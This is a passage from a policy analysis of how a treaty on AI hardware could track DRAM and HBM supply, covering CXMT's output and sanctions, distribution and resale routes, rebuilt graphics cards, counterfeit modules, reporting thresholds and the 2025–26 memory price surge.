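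CXMT's products range from DDR4 and LPDDR4X to DDR5 and LPDDR5X, according to its prospectus, as reported in Liao's *CXMT IPO*. At a 2025 trade fair it showed DDR5 running at 8 Gb/s per pin and LPDDR5X at 10.7 Gb/s, according to The Component Club's *Could China Dominate the RAM Market?* (2026). This LPDDR5X is faster than the 9.6 Gb/s modules described earlier for Nvidia's Vera servers. CXMT has also reportedly begun mass production of LPDDR6 (TrendForce, *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants*, 2026).

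CXMT lags further behind in manufacturing than in chip speed. Its newest process matches the leaders' 1a process, two generations behind the 1c process that Samsung now uses. Morningstar estimates that the gap has shrunk from 6–9 years to 3–4 years. Wang and colleagues calculate that CXMT's cost per bit for DDR5 is over 30% higher than the three leaders'. Buyers still pay for its memory in a shortage, and the extra cost would matter little to a government that wanted the memory for AI.

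CXMT runs two fabs near Hefei and one in Beijing, each processing roughly 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT targets 30% DRAM memory market share by 2030*. Most estimates of its capacity at the end of 2026 fall between 325,000 wafers a month (Morningstar) and 350,000 (Wang and colleagues). CXMT is building more fabs near Shanghai and Hefei and considering a sixth, in Beijing. Together, these would raise its capacity above 600,000 wafers a month.

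CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan (about $17.6 billion), seven times that of a year earlier, with a gross margin of 89.5%, 박 reports. Its share of world DRAM revenue rose from 5% to 10% in the year to the second quarter of 2026 and then slipped to 9%. Most of the revenue growth came from higher prices. In the first quarter, CXMT shipped only 11% more bits than in the quarter before, while its average price rose by about 57%.

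CXMT's shares began trading in Shanghai on July 27, 2026, after a sale that raised 57.9 billion yuan. The sale was the largest since the city's STAR Market for technology companies opened, according to TrendForce's *China's DRAM Maker CXMT to Debut Jul. 27* (2026). CXMT allocated 20.5 billion yuan of the proceeds to production lines and DRAM technology and 9 billion to longer-term research. Wang and colleagues found no mention of HBM in the prospectus. This is only weak evidence that CXMT has no large HBM plans, because a company exposed to US sanctions has good reason not to disclose them.

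### Whether American companies should buy from it

DRAM prices roughly quadrupled between the fall of 2025 and August 2026 (Akhter, *The True Cost of Cheap Chips*, 2026), and American companies began to look at CXMT as a supplier. Apple reportedly tested CXMT's DRAM for devices sold in China and sought White House approval to use it (Semafor, *Chinese chip giant plays down US curbs*, 2026). In August, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the administration was opposed, according to a blog post by the Japanese company TIMEWELL. HP, Asus and Acer already put small amounts of CXMT memory in laptops sold outside the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Three major PC makers now using Chinese memory*.

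US law still restricts only some buyers of CXMT chips. The Pentagon named CXMT a Chinese military company in January 2025. A revised list without CXMT appeared in the Federal Register in February 2026, but the government withdrew it on February 13, according to S&P Global (2026). The 188-company list published in June includes CXMT (TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026)). The listing restricts defense procurement, and from December 2027 a separate law will bar federal agencies from buying products that contain CXMT chips. Private companies may still buy them.

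CXMT sued the Pentagon on August 28, 2026, to have its "Chinese military company" designation removed. It told the court that it makes its chips "for civilian and commercial use, not for military use" (*Chipmaker CXMT sues Pentagon over 'Chinese military company' designation*, 2026). It also argues that the chips follow standard JEDEC specifications (Tom's Hardware, *China's top DRAM maker CXMT sues Pentagon over its blacklisting*). Both points may be true, but they would not settle whether a treaty body should control the chips, because MegaTrain and similar programs also keep their training data in standard DDR.

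Members of Congress want stronger measures. In July 2026 Representatives John Moolenaar and George Whitesides asked the Commerce Department to ban purchases of Chinese memory for AI systems, data centers and critical infrastructure, and to consider adding CXMT to the Entity List. Listing would require suppliers to get a license before selling the company American technology (House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Whitesides to Secretary Lutnick* (2026)). Two weeks later, Charles Schumer and six other senators from both parties urged Apple to give up CXMT altogether.

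The case for buying from CXMT rests on the memory shortage. ChinaTalk's *Should the US Buy from CXMT?* concludes that the United States should welcome Chinese memory in products sold in China, because another supplier would lower prices for American firms and consumers. Buyers would save little on CXMT's chips. Wang and colleagues put its prices in early 2026 only 5% to 10% below the leaders', and the senators cite reports that it sometimes charges more. The larger benefit would come from the added supply, since each CXMT chip in a phone sold in Shanghai would leave a Samsung or Micron chip for another buyer.

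The case for refusing rests on security and dependence. In the *Letter to Apple CEO Tim Cook re PRC memory producers* (2026), from Senator Schumer's office, the senators compare memory to steel, batteries and shipbuilding, where they say subsidized Chinese capacity drove foreign producers out. They also doubt that Apple would keep the chips in China, because once it has approved a part, using it worldwide takes one purchasing decision. *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (Williams 2026), a CSIS analysis, describes companies as caught between short-term needs and longer-term considerations.

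A ban on foreign purchases from CXMT would do little to limit China's AI hardware, because CXMT can sell everything it makes at home, where its customers include Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance and Tencent (Global Times' *CXMT Corp passes IPO review, plans 2nd-largest fundraising after SMIC* (2026)). Foreign sales might help a treaty, because other countries would have records of some of CXMT's shipments and the company would have customers to lose if China broke the agreement. But a buyer that depended on CXMT would lobby its own government not to punish China, as Apple's reported request for assurances against future sanctions on CXMT suggests.

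### Fast memory under sanctions

The 2024 rule stopped most foreign sales of HBM to China and restricted the tools for making it. CXMT has made HBM2 and is trying to make HBM3 in volume. Wang and colleagues estimate that 35% of its HBM3 dies work and that 70% of those survive stacking, an overall yield of about 25%. They put CXMT's HBM capacity at about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, nearly 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Standard DRAM currently earns CXMT more than HBM, so they expect government pressure to drive most of the increase.

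AI Frontiers bases its guess of 600,000 H100-class accelerators in 2026 on Chinese output of about 7 million HBM "dies", but the arithmetic works only if "dies" means stacks. At eight stacks per accelerator and a 30% loss in packaging, 7 million stacks would equip about 610,000 accelerators. Under the same assumptions, 7 million single dies, stacked eight high, would equip about 77,000.

The figures from Wang and colleagues give a result between the two. If CXMT's HBM capacity rose steadily during 2026 and each wafer had room for 500 dies, a 25% yield would give about 3.3 million stacks, enough for about 290,000 accelerators with the same packaging loss. That estimate is probably too high, because wafers started in the last quarter would not become finished memory until 2027. Even so, 3.3 million stacks is only about a quarter of the 13 million that Chinese companies reportedly bought before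 the rule took effect, so inspectors in China today would learn more from checking warehouses than from checking CXMT's stacking lines.

Wang and colleagues expect Huawei and CXMT to develop a custom HBM that does not follow JEDEC's industry standards. It could make up some of the gap in bandwidth. Downing reported in November 2026 that Huawei was already shipping its own HBM, but Downing did not name the maker.

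CXMT is also working on customized DRAM that would not need the controlled HBM tools. *China's CXMT Is Betting On Customized DRAM To Circumvent U.S. Sanctions* (Sohail, 2026) describes a shift toward 3D DRAM and 3D integrated circuits, which build or stack circuits in layers. Samsung and SK hynix are researching the same designs but moving cautiously because standard DRAM is so profitable. According to Sohail, Chinese companies have made samples and have customer projects under way, but nobody knows whether the designs can match HBM in AI inference or what yields they will reach in volume production.

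| Memory | Status in late 2026 | Under a definition that lists JEDEC's HBM standards | Under the US density definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDR5 and LPDDR5X | In mass production | Not covered | Not covered |
| HBM3 | Low yield, little output | Covered | Covered |
| Huawei's own HBM | Shipping, maker unknown | Not covered if it departs from the standards | Covered above 2 GB/s per mm² |
| Custom stacked DRAM | Samples and customer projects | Not covered | Uncertain, especially when joined to a processor |

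A definition by name would therefore miss the two products that China has the most reason to develop. The density test would probably cover Huawei's HBM, because a stack of the usual 121 square millimeters reaches the threshold at 242 GB/s, and even an ordinary HBM2 stack supplies more than that. Stacked DRAM joined to a processor might escape the test by counting as a processing package, and so might Qualcomm's HBC.

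Counting vertical connections through the silicon could catch HBC, but it might fail if CXMT bonded a single memory die face to face with a processor. The data would then cross between metal pads on the two surfaces, and the memory die might need few connections through its silicon. A treaty would have to count every data connection between the dies, however the maker formed it.

### If China is a party

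CXMT's fabs are as hard to hide as any other DRAM plant, and analysts and reporters already follow them closely. The treaty would have to list the plants themselves, because CXMT controls some fabs in which it has only a minority stake. It holds about 31% of the economic interest but over 73% of the votes in each of two fab companies, one of them in Beijing.

Inspectors would also have to visit other Chinese companies. The government is pressing CXMT to share its technology with three of them, according to Citrini, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *CXMT close to matching Micron's memory capacity in 2026, research claims*.

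| Company | Main DRAM sites | Wafers a month, end of 2026 | Wafers a month, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT | Hefei, Beijing; Shanghai under construction | 350,000 | 950,000 |
| YMTC and its subsidiary XMC | Wuhan | 50,000 | 200,000 |
| Swaysure | Shenzhen | None yet | 140,000 |
| JHICC | Jinjiang | None yet | 120,000 |
| Total | | 400,000 | 1,410,000 |

The 2030 forecast assumes that all four companies can get the tools. Even so, the list has only those four companies and about six cities, which a treaty body could cover with a permanent staff.

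CXMT's low HBM yield would make its reports harder to check than those of an experienced maker. At 30,000 wafers a month and a 25% yield, CXMT would make about 470,000 stacks a month. If its true yield were 30% but it declared 25%, it could divert about 94,000 stacks a month, enough for some 11,700 accelerators. Counting finished stacks would be safer than relying on declared yields, but inspectors would also have to visit outside packaging firms such as Tongfu Microelectronics, which has worked closely with CXMT.

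Beijing might object to inspections because they could reveal more than memory production. Foreign inspectors in CXMT's fabs could find evidence for the Korean cases over leaked Samsung technology, or machines that a supplier had sold in breach of export controls. China would probably insist that the treaty body keep such findings confidential. The United States and South Korea would then have to decide whether verifying memory production was worth giving up that evidence. CXMT itself might benefit from inspections, since it is trying to convince an American court that its business is civilian.

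### If China is not a party

Controls on foreign memory would then resemble the existing US controls, and their effect would depend on what CXMT could replace. CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 implies sales of roughly 1.2 EB at the industry's average price of $1.90 per gigabit. At that rate, one percent of a year's output would supply about 290,000 accelerators with 160 GB each.

A ban on foreign DDR5 and LPDDR5X would still hurt China badly. China uses around 30% of the world's memory, much of it in phones and PCs that it exports, while CXMT makes about 9% of the world's DRAM bits. But if the government gave AI companies first claim on CXMT's output, the shortage would fall on phone and PC makers, and the ban would mostly harm trade that the treaty had no reason to restrict.

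CXMT does not make GDDR7, so GDDR7 looks like a better target for controls than LPDDR5X, but a Chinese designer could switch to LPDDR5X. An accelerator with Crescent Island's 1,280 data pins and CXMT's 10.7 Gb/s chips would have about 1.7 TB/s of memory bandwidth, nearly as much as an RTX 5090 has with GDDR7. The accelerator would need more than twice as many memory data pins as the RTX 5090, and CXMT would have to supply chips of that speed in volume. These are real difficulties, but they would not stop a government-backed project.

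Equipment controls would limit CXMT more than controls on finished memory, though they do more to slow its progress than to limit its current output. CXMT cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the leaders use for their newest DRAM, and Morningstar expects conventional improvements to become much harder for it after the next generation. It can keep improving its DRAM for a while by exposing each layer several times with older immersion machines, but this causes more defects and slows production. AI Frontiers notes that Dutch and Japanese firms can still sell some immersion machines to China, and cites an analysis that CXMT probably has enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027.

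The Component Club gives the density of CXMT's 16-gigabit DDR5 chip as 0.239 gigabits per square millimeter. On density alone, a plant making this chip would have fallen outside the first US definition of an advanced DRAM factory but falls within the corrected one. A treaty that limited tool sales to non-parties would have the same difficulty setting a threshold as chips improve.

The MATCH Act, a bill proposed in Congress, could restrict sales of the better immersion machines. Citrini expects the Chinese toolmaker SMEE to have its own immersion scanners in volume production by early 2027, but Tom's Hardware does not expect Chinese tools to produce much DRAM before the early 2030s. That caution seems justified, since as of August 2026 neither SMEE nor its main Chinese rival had delivered a commercial immersion machine. The 2024 US controls do not cover equipment for hybrid bonding, which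 joins dies directly and could become important for both future HBM and custom stacked DRAM.

### If China joins and later leaves

The hardest case is if China joins the treaty, builds memory capacity under inspection and then withdraws, because the treaty would have no way to remove the fabs. If CXMT had the 100,000 HBM wafers a month that Wang and colleagues expect for 2028, it could make about 1.6 million stacks a month even at today's poor yield. That would be enough for about 195,000 accelerators a month, if China also had the processors.

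Nuclear inspectors have faced this problem. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a country leave with three months' notice. North Korea expelled inspectors at the end of 2002, announced its withdrawal in January 2003, and then extracted plutonium from fuel that the IAEA had been monitoring. A memory treaty could require a longer notice period and keep inspectors in place until it ended. That would help only if the other parties used the extra time, and a government planning to break out could still expel the inspectors early.

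Limits on what a party may build would be a more reliable safeguard. A cap on stacking and bonding equipment, combined with a low limit on HBM stockpiles, would slow a breakout without restricting phone memory. CXMT would have to obtain and tune the extra machines before it could switch its ordinary DRAM lines to HBM. Capping all of CXMT's wafers would be unacceptable to China and mostly pointless, since nearly all of them go into ordinary products.

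Equipment sales, by contrast, would make it easier for China to withdraw. China would probably ask for access to foreign chipmaking machines in return for joining, and it would keep any machines delivered during the treaty if it left. Foreign suppliers could keep some leverage by servicing the machines themselves and stopping if China withdrew, but that leverage would weaken as Chinese toolmakers improved. China would also worry about the United States leaving first and cutting off foreign memory. It would then need every wafer CXMT could make, so it has a strong reason to keep building fabs whatever the treaty allows it to import.

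## Distributors, module makers and the second-hand trade in memory chips

Inspectors at CXMT's fabs would know how many chips were shipped, but usually not who ended up with them, because CXMT sells mostly to distributors. They accounted for 86% of its sales in 2024 and 73% in the first half of 2025, according to its stock-market prospectus, *招股说明书* (2025). Every HBM stack, by contrast, passes through a packaging plant, where someone outside the memory company can count it. Ordinary DRAM reaches its users by several routes, some with better records than others.

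### Routes out of the factory

Large buyers, such as phone brands, server makers and cloud companies, sign contracts directly with the memory makers. During the shortage, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron signed contracts, mainly with large North American technology companies, under which the final payment depends on market prices at the end of the term (Tom's Hardware's *Samsung and SK hynix shorten memory contracts*). Both sides need exact delivery records to work out the bill, and inspectors could use those records too. The chips go to the buyer's assembly plant, which can usually match a batch of chips to a batch of phones or servers, but the records don't follow a phone after someone buys it.

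Smaller device makers usually buy from authorized distributors, which order from the memory maker and resell in smaller lots. The distributor knows its own customer, but the memory maker may know only the distributor. Large companies in China appear to buy this way too. LPDDR made up 83% of CXMT's sales in 2024, and at least 69% of its total sales that year must have been LPDDR sold through distributors. Its LPDDR customers include the country's biggest phone brands.

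Some of CXMT's distributors are large. Its five largest customers took 67% of its sales in 2024, and only 14% of its sales were direct. Even if all the direct sales went to those five, distributors among them must have bought at least 53% of everything CXMT sold. The same calculation gives at least 33% for the first half of 2025. A treaty body could therefore learn a good deal about CXMT's shipments from a handful of companies. The prospectus names one of the main customers, GigaDevice, which CXMT's chairman controls, but identifies at least four others only by letter.

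Module makers buy chips, solder them to boards and sell the modules under their own brands, mostly to people who build or upgrade PCs. Each module has its own serial number, but only its maker can say which chips are on it, and only if it kept a record. According to TrendForce's *Tight Upstream Supply and Restocking Drive 2024 DRAM Module Revenue Growth* (2025), module makers had revenue of $13.3 billion in 2024. Kingston, an American company, took 66% of that, and the five largest makers together took 81%.

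On the spot market, traders buy and sell surplus chips and modules at the day's price. A chip may pass through several traders, who have no commercial reason to record its origin. Merchants at Huaqiangbei, the electronics market in Shenzhen, sell memory from both CXMT and Samsung (Yicai Global's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest*).

| Route | Who holds the chip after the factory | Best record | Where the trail usually ends | Share |
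|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Packaging plant, then the AI chip's designer | Number of stacks in each finished chip | Data center | All HBM |
| Direct contract | Device maker or its assembly contractor | Delivery records | Sale of the finished device | Probably most DRAM from the three largest makers |
| Distributor | Distributor, then a device maker | Distributor's invoices | Distributor's customer | 73% of CXMT's sales in the first half of 2025 |
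| Module maker | Module maker, wholesaler, shop | Module's serial number | Shop | At most about 14% of all DRAM by value in 2024 |
| Spot market | Traders, often several in turn | Invoices, if any | First or second trader | Small |

The module makers' share is their revenue divided by the research firm Omdia's figure of $97.6 billion for the whole DRAM market in 2024, quoted in CXMT (2025). This share is an upper limit because the price of a module includes the board, the assembly and the seller's margin. The spot market entry is based on Tom's Hardware's *DDR4 spot prices fall for first time in nearly a year*, which calls spot sales a small fraction of memory shipments. The routes overlap because module makers buy from distributors and traders as well as from the factories.

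The shortage further mixed the customers of memory makers and module makers. By December 2025 memory makers were favoring strategic clients and had cut off some others, who turned to more expensive modules (TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Dec. 2025* (2025)). Two months later, PC and other device makers were increasingly buying from module makers to cover shortages, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Feb. 2026* (2026). A treaty body that flagged laptop makers for buying from module makers such as Kingston instead of memory makers such as Samsung would have raised many false alarms that winter.

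Middlemen also hold stock. TrendForce's *Memory Spot Price Update* (2026) reported in January that suppliers and traders were holding back inventory, and Tom's Hardware later described Chinese distributors clearing stock they had built up at the top of the price rally. If a treaty had entered into force in January, the opening count would have had to include this stock, and the memory makers could not have supplied the figure.

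### Chips with a second life

When a data center retires a server, it can sell the memory, and dealers recover the chips for use on new modules. Traders call these reballed chips because they need new solder balls. In August 2023, a temporary halt in the flow of reused chips helped push up spot prices, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Average Prices have not yet recovered, and Wafer Price Increases Continue* (2023). In late 2024, some module makers bought more reused server chips to cut costs.

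Future supplies of second-hand server memory will be large. Omdia estimates that servers took about 11 billion GB of DRAM in 2024. If servers last about five years, most of that memory will leave them around 2029. The 12.8 petabytes that would equip 100,000 accelerators is 0.12% of the 2024 total. Old server memory is too slow to replace HBM beside an AI processor but adequate for offload. One of the MegaTrain tests kept its training data in DDR4, the generation that data centers are now retiring.

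Counting at the factory cannot help with these chips, because a count would have recorded them years earlier as memory for an ordinary server.

### Graphics cards with twice the memory

The best-documented case of reuse for AI involves Nvidia's gaming cards in China. After US rules blocked sales of the RTX 4090 to China in late 2023, factories there began taking the cards apart and converting them into AI accelerators (Tom's Hardware's *Sidestepping GPU ban, Chinese factories dismantle and transform Nvidia RTX 4090*). Later conversions also doubled the memory. OC3D's *Chinese developers create modified 48GB Nvidia RTX 4090D* describes Chinese companies using modified cards in AI cloud servers, including an RTX 4090D, the slightly slower version of the 4090 that Nvidia made for China, with 48 GB instead of 24 GB, and an RTX 4080 Super with 32 GB instead of 16 GB.

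Nobody has published a count of the rebuilt cards, but the reports suggest a small industry rather than a few enthusiasts. Suppliers sold a conversion kit for about $142 (Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules*). Some Chinese data centers had enough 48 GB cards to sell their surplus, though it is unclear whether they had ever used the surplus cards (Tech Critter's *Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090D 48GB dumped by Chinese data centers*). The 32 GB cards have reached China's second-hand market, where buyers cannot find out who rebuilt them (TweakTown's *RTX 4080 graphics cards with 32GB VRAM*).

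Doubling the memory of an RTX 4090 to 48 GB takes twelve more chips of GDDR6X, a fast variety of GDDR6 that only Micron makes. In the conversion that Tom's Hardware describes, a technician took them from defective graphics cards. A treaty body that had counted every GDDR6X chip Micron ever shipped could still have missed the new 48 GB card, because its memory had left the factory years earlier inside other products.

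The conversion also escapes a limit on bandwidth, because it adds memory without adding to the card's 384 data pins. Bandwidth stays at about 1,000 GB/s, below the reported American limit of 1,400 GB/s. A limit on capacity would cover the added memory, but inspectors would have to know about it. With 24 GB each, it takes 54 RTX 4090Ds to pass the draft agreement's limit of 1,280 GB per cluster, and about the same number to pass its computing limit. With 48 GB each, it takes 27 to pass the memory limit. An owner of 40 rebuilt cards would have 1,920 GB, but inspectors using Nvidia's specifications would count 960 GB, which is below the limit. They would have to examine the cards themselves to find the extra memory.

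### What identifies a chip

A DRAM package has a few characters printed on top that show the type of part and the batch or date of manufacture. The die inside the package usually holds the memory maker's own identifier. A module has a label and a small chip that stores the module's maker, part number and serial number.

| Mark | What it identifies | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Part code on the package | Type, capacity and speed | Counterfeiters re-mark the package |
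| Batch or date code | A group of thousands of chips | Re-marking; traders mix batches |
| Module label and serial number | One module and its maker | Counterfeiters copy labels; a rebuilt module gets a new identity |
| Identifier in the silicon | One die | Survives re-marking, but only the memory maker can say what it means |

The marks printed on a memory chip are weak evidence of what it is. In a case from August 2026, a buyer opened a second-hand Kingston module labeled as 32 GB of DDR5 and found DDR4 chips inside. 3DMGame's *内存造假新套路！使用DDR4颗粒伪装DDR5* (2026) explains that the counterfeiter had put a genuine Micron code for a 2 GB DDR5 part on DDR4 packages of the same size. The heat spreader and the anti-counterfeiting label looked normal. The only sign of the swap was the pattern of electrical contacts under the chips, which is hidden until a chip is removed from the board.

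Unlike this counterfeiter, an evader would want to make good memory look unremarkable. They could re-mark the chips in the same way or list them as scrap, since some rejected dies still work. Inspectors could detect both tricks by testing the chips and checking the identifier in the silicon against the memory makers' databases, if the makers shared them. Even then, the identifier would lead only to the chip's first buyer, perhaps a server company that had legitimately sold the machine five years earlier.

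### Fakes and hoarding in the shortage

High prices led to a range of counterfeits in 2026. In May a Japanese buyer cut open DDR5 laptop modules and found pieces of plastic instead of memory (Tom's Hardware's *Scammers are selling fake DDR5 with empty plastic chips*). Another seller in Japan auctioned nine fake SK hynix modules for about $76, describing them as possibly faulty (PC Gamer's *We're starting to get convincing counterfeit DDR5 modules*).

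Better copies appeared in China. At a trade show in Taipei in June, G.Skill and V-Color, two makers of memory for gaming PCs, confirmed that forgeries of their DDR5 modules were on sale in China. The forgeries had the same circuit boards and heat spreaders as the originals, and V-Color said some of its customers were selling less (Tom's Hardware's *Counterfeit G.Skill and V-Color DDR5 modules hit Chinese marketplaces*). V-Color had not obtained a sample, so it could not say which chips were inside. 黑白 (2026), in *DDR5假货国内泛滥！马甲、PCB全复刻*, suggests that second-hand chips would make such forgery easy, since boards are simple to copy and new chips are hard to get. Smaller phone and laptop makers now also have to test for fakes, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *AI-induced memory shortage is changing how devices are built*.

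Most of this is petty fraud, and it added very little to anyone's supply of memory. It matters for a treaty because a company that had diverted real modules could replace them with plastic ones, and an inspector who only counted labels would find nothing missing. Inspectors would have to plug in a random sample of modules and test them.

There is less evidence of diversion. Traders did move HBM to China attached to simple processors, but most sales of ordinary DRAM were unrestricted, so buyers had no rule to evade. The memory makers worried about hoarding instead. In January 2026 Nikkei Asia reported that Samsung, SK hynix and Micron had begun asking customers to disclose their own customers and order volumes (TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix and Micron Reportedly Rein In Orders to Curb Hoarding* (2026)). EMSNow's *Big three memory chip manufacturers policing customers to prevent hoarding*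 quotes one source as saying that the three companies "asked us about who we will supply to".

### What reporting duties would cost

Those questions are close to a know-your-customer rule, which requires a seller to find out who the buyer is and what the goods are for. They show that memory makers can impose such a rule quickly when it suits them, as it did when memory was scarce and they wanted it to go to genuine customers. In a glut they would gladly sell to anyone, so a treaty would have to make the duty permanent.

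American licenses for the H200 already require exporters to identify downstream users and restrict resale. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) describes these terms and explains that they are hard to audit once the chips are in China, because buyers can redirect them and shell companies can hide who the buyers are. If China joined a treaty and admitted auditors, access would be less of a problem, but shell companies would remain a problem.

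The burden of supervision depends on how far down the supply chain the duty reaches. Seven companies make nearly all DRAM, and eight module makers took 83% of module revenue in 2024. But a single module maker can sell through more than 600 distributors. If the eight largest each had 600 and shared none, regulators would have 4,800 distributors to supervise, not counting the chipmakers' own distributors and the stalls at Huaqiangbei. A duty limited to the memory makers, the main module makers and the largest distributors would be manageable and would cover most new memory, but regulators would lose track of chips at the second or third sale.

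Bulk declarations would instead require every seller to report any sale above a certain size. Suppose the threshold were 100,000 GB, the memory of about 6,000 ordinary PCs. Omdia's forecasts for 2026 add up to about 41 billion GB of DRAM, so factories could make at most about 410,000 such sales that year. The true number would be far smaller because big buyers order much more at a time, though resales would add to it. Even a few thousand declarations a year would be a heavier load than the ten or so discrepancy reports that BIS expected under its HBM exception.

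Buyers can evade a threshold by splitting their orders. A buyer who wanted 160 GB for each of 10,000 accelerators would need 1.6 million GB, or 17 purchases just below the threshold. Tang and Tran report the same weakness in proposals to monitor rented computing power. Participants in their working group thought that if a job could be split across ten clusters, the threshold might have to be ten times lower. A memory threshold of 10,000 GB would cover an order for 625 office PCs and could produce over four million declarations a year. It would be better to require sellers to add up each customer's purchases over a quarter, though this would work only as well as sellers could identify their customers.

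Registering modules instead of chips would cut the number of items made in 2026 from some 20 billion to about 550 million, assuming 64 GB modules for server DDR and 16 GB modules for PC memory. That many modules is about five times the number of HBM stacks, and a database could easily hold them. But the register would miss the memory in phones and other mobile devices, which never goes on a module and makes up about 31% of all DRAM. The register would also begin at the module maker, so a module built from reused chips would enter it as new.

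Asking module makers to report chips bought as well as modules sold would close part of that gap, since inspectors could compare the gigabytes bought and sold, as they would compare inputs and outputs at a fab. Reports from five companies would cover about four-fifths of the module business. The firms outside the top eight would still matter, because they sold about $2.3 billion of modules in 2024. At that year's average DRAM price of about $3.40 per GB, that is more than 600 million GB, or roughly 50 times the memory for 100,000 accelerators.

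## The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026 as a test of market signals

Registers and sales reports need the cooperation of thousands of sellers, while memory prices are already public. A treaty body might therefore hope to detect a hidden AI buildout by watching prices, since a government that secretly bought large amounts of memory would leave less for everyone else. The shortage that began in autumn 2025 is a good test because AI demand pushed prices up and analysts published estimates throughout.

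### Prices quarter by quarter

Most DRAM is sold at contract prices, which memory makers and large buyers negotiate for a quarter or longer. The table gives TrendForce's estimates of the quarter-to-quarter change in contract prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except HBM).

| Quarter | Successive forecasts | Latest estimate | DRAM industry revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 8–13%, then 18–23% | 45–50% | $53.6 billion |
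| First quarter of 2026 | 55–60%, then 90–95% | 93–98% | $97 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 58–63% | 58–63% | about $155 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 13–18% | 13–18% | $192.6 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 10–15% | 10–15% | not yet known |

If the last forecast holds, conventional DRAM will cost about six times as much at the end of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. Before this shortage, the steepest quarterly price rises were around 35%, according to TrendForce's *AI Architecture Evolution to Drive Memory Market to New Revenue Peak* (2026).

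An inspector watching only HBM prices in early 2026 would have seen them fall during the largest AI buildout in history. *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* (Zafar, 2026) explains that buyers and makers set HBM prices once a year, so the 2026 price could not follow the market. Other memory prices rose. LPDDR5X prices rose by about 90% in the first quarter of 2026, and *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Keep Rising and Squeeze Smartphone Builds* (2026) reports that TrendForce forecast a rise of 78–83% in the second. GDDR prices also rose through the year. By early 2026, a wafer of 64 GB DDR5 server modules earned more than a wafer of HBM. TrendForce now expects the average HBM price to rise 121% in 2027 (TrendForce, *Press Releases*, 2026).

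Spot prices gave mixed signals in July 2026. Han (2026) reported in *DDR5 module spot prices hit record highs* that DDR5 modules had reached record spot prices even as contract price increases slowed. Read (2026) reported in *China Memory Prices Show Early Signs of Easing* that prices for second-hand DDR4 modules at Huaqiangbei had fallen more than 30% from their peak.

Forecasts of the market's size kept changing too. In January 2026, TrendForce expected DRAM revenue of $404.3 billion for the year, and the industry passed that figure within three quarters. In May, TrendForce raised its forecast for all memory, including flash storage, from $551.6 billion to $889.3 billion (TrendForce's *Agentic AI Drives Structural Expansion in Memory Demand* (2026)). Most recently, in November, it cut its 2027 forecast for DRAM alone to $1.153 trillion, according to IT之家's *TrendForce下调2027年存储器产值预估，DRAM合约价下半年有望持平*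 (2026).

### Why prices rose

The shortage began with HBM, which takes several times as much wafer area per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM. Memory makers had cut production of older memory to concentrate on HBM, and by November 2025 electronics companies around the world were short of ordinary memory chips (Baptista, *Nvidia shift to smartphone-style memory could double server-memory prices by end-2026*).

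Server demand then became the main cause. DRAMeXchange's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) reports that cloud companies began buying general-purpose servers as well as AI servers because AI agents run many ordinary programs. Counterpoint Research's figures, in 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026), show the number of GPUs per CPU in cloud AI systems falling from four to two. They also show third-quarter DDR revenue at six times its level a year earlier, while HBM revenue nearly doubled.

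Long-term contracts tightened the market further. According to Evertiq, North American cloud companies ordered still more server modules after signing multi-year agreements, and these extra orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter. Smaller buyers had to compete for what was left. PC makers also kept buying aggressively in late 2026, despite weakening laptop sales, because they expected tight supply in 2027 (蘇 (2026), in *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*).

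Makers could not add much supply in response, and Counterpoint expects most new fabs to start production only in 2028.

### What outsiders learned, and when

Analysts recognized the shortage early but badly underestimated it. On October 29, 2025, four weeks into the quarter, TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025) predicted that contract prices would rise 18–23%, less than half the actual increase. The firm's forecast for the next quarter was too low by a similar margin until it was revised in February.

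Even past prices were uncertain. In January, TrendForce estimated that prices rose 53–58% in the fourth quarter of 2025, but its later figure, which I-Connect007 published, was 45–50%. 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports press estimates collected by TrendForce of price rises of about 80%, 40% and 20% for the last three quarters of 2026. Compounded, these give a final price 45% higher than TrendForce's own figures imply.

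Prices are hard to interpret partly because they also depend on how companies negotiate. In spring 2026 Samsung appeared to be raising phone-memory prices in one large step and SK hynix in several smaller ones (TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (2026)). Makers also raised the prices of cheaper products to narrow price gaps between products, according to DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026).

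In the third quarter of 2026, GDDR prices rose even though laptop demand was weak and Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, which uses GDDR7, had not brought the orders that suppliers expected. Prices rose because makers had moved capacity to other products (DRAMeXchange's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026)). An outsider who took the higher prices as a sign of more AI cards would have been wrong.

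By late 2026, prices no longer fully reflected scarcity. Long-term agreements set price floors and ceilings, as Counterpoint explains in GamesBeat, and ceilings now cover nearly half of the volume purchased. In October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that price growth had slowed sharply while industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30% to 50%. TrendForce expects total shipments to grow, so those sources were perhaps describing the supply left for smaller buyers.

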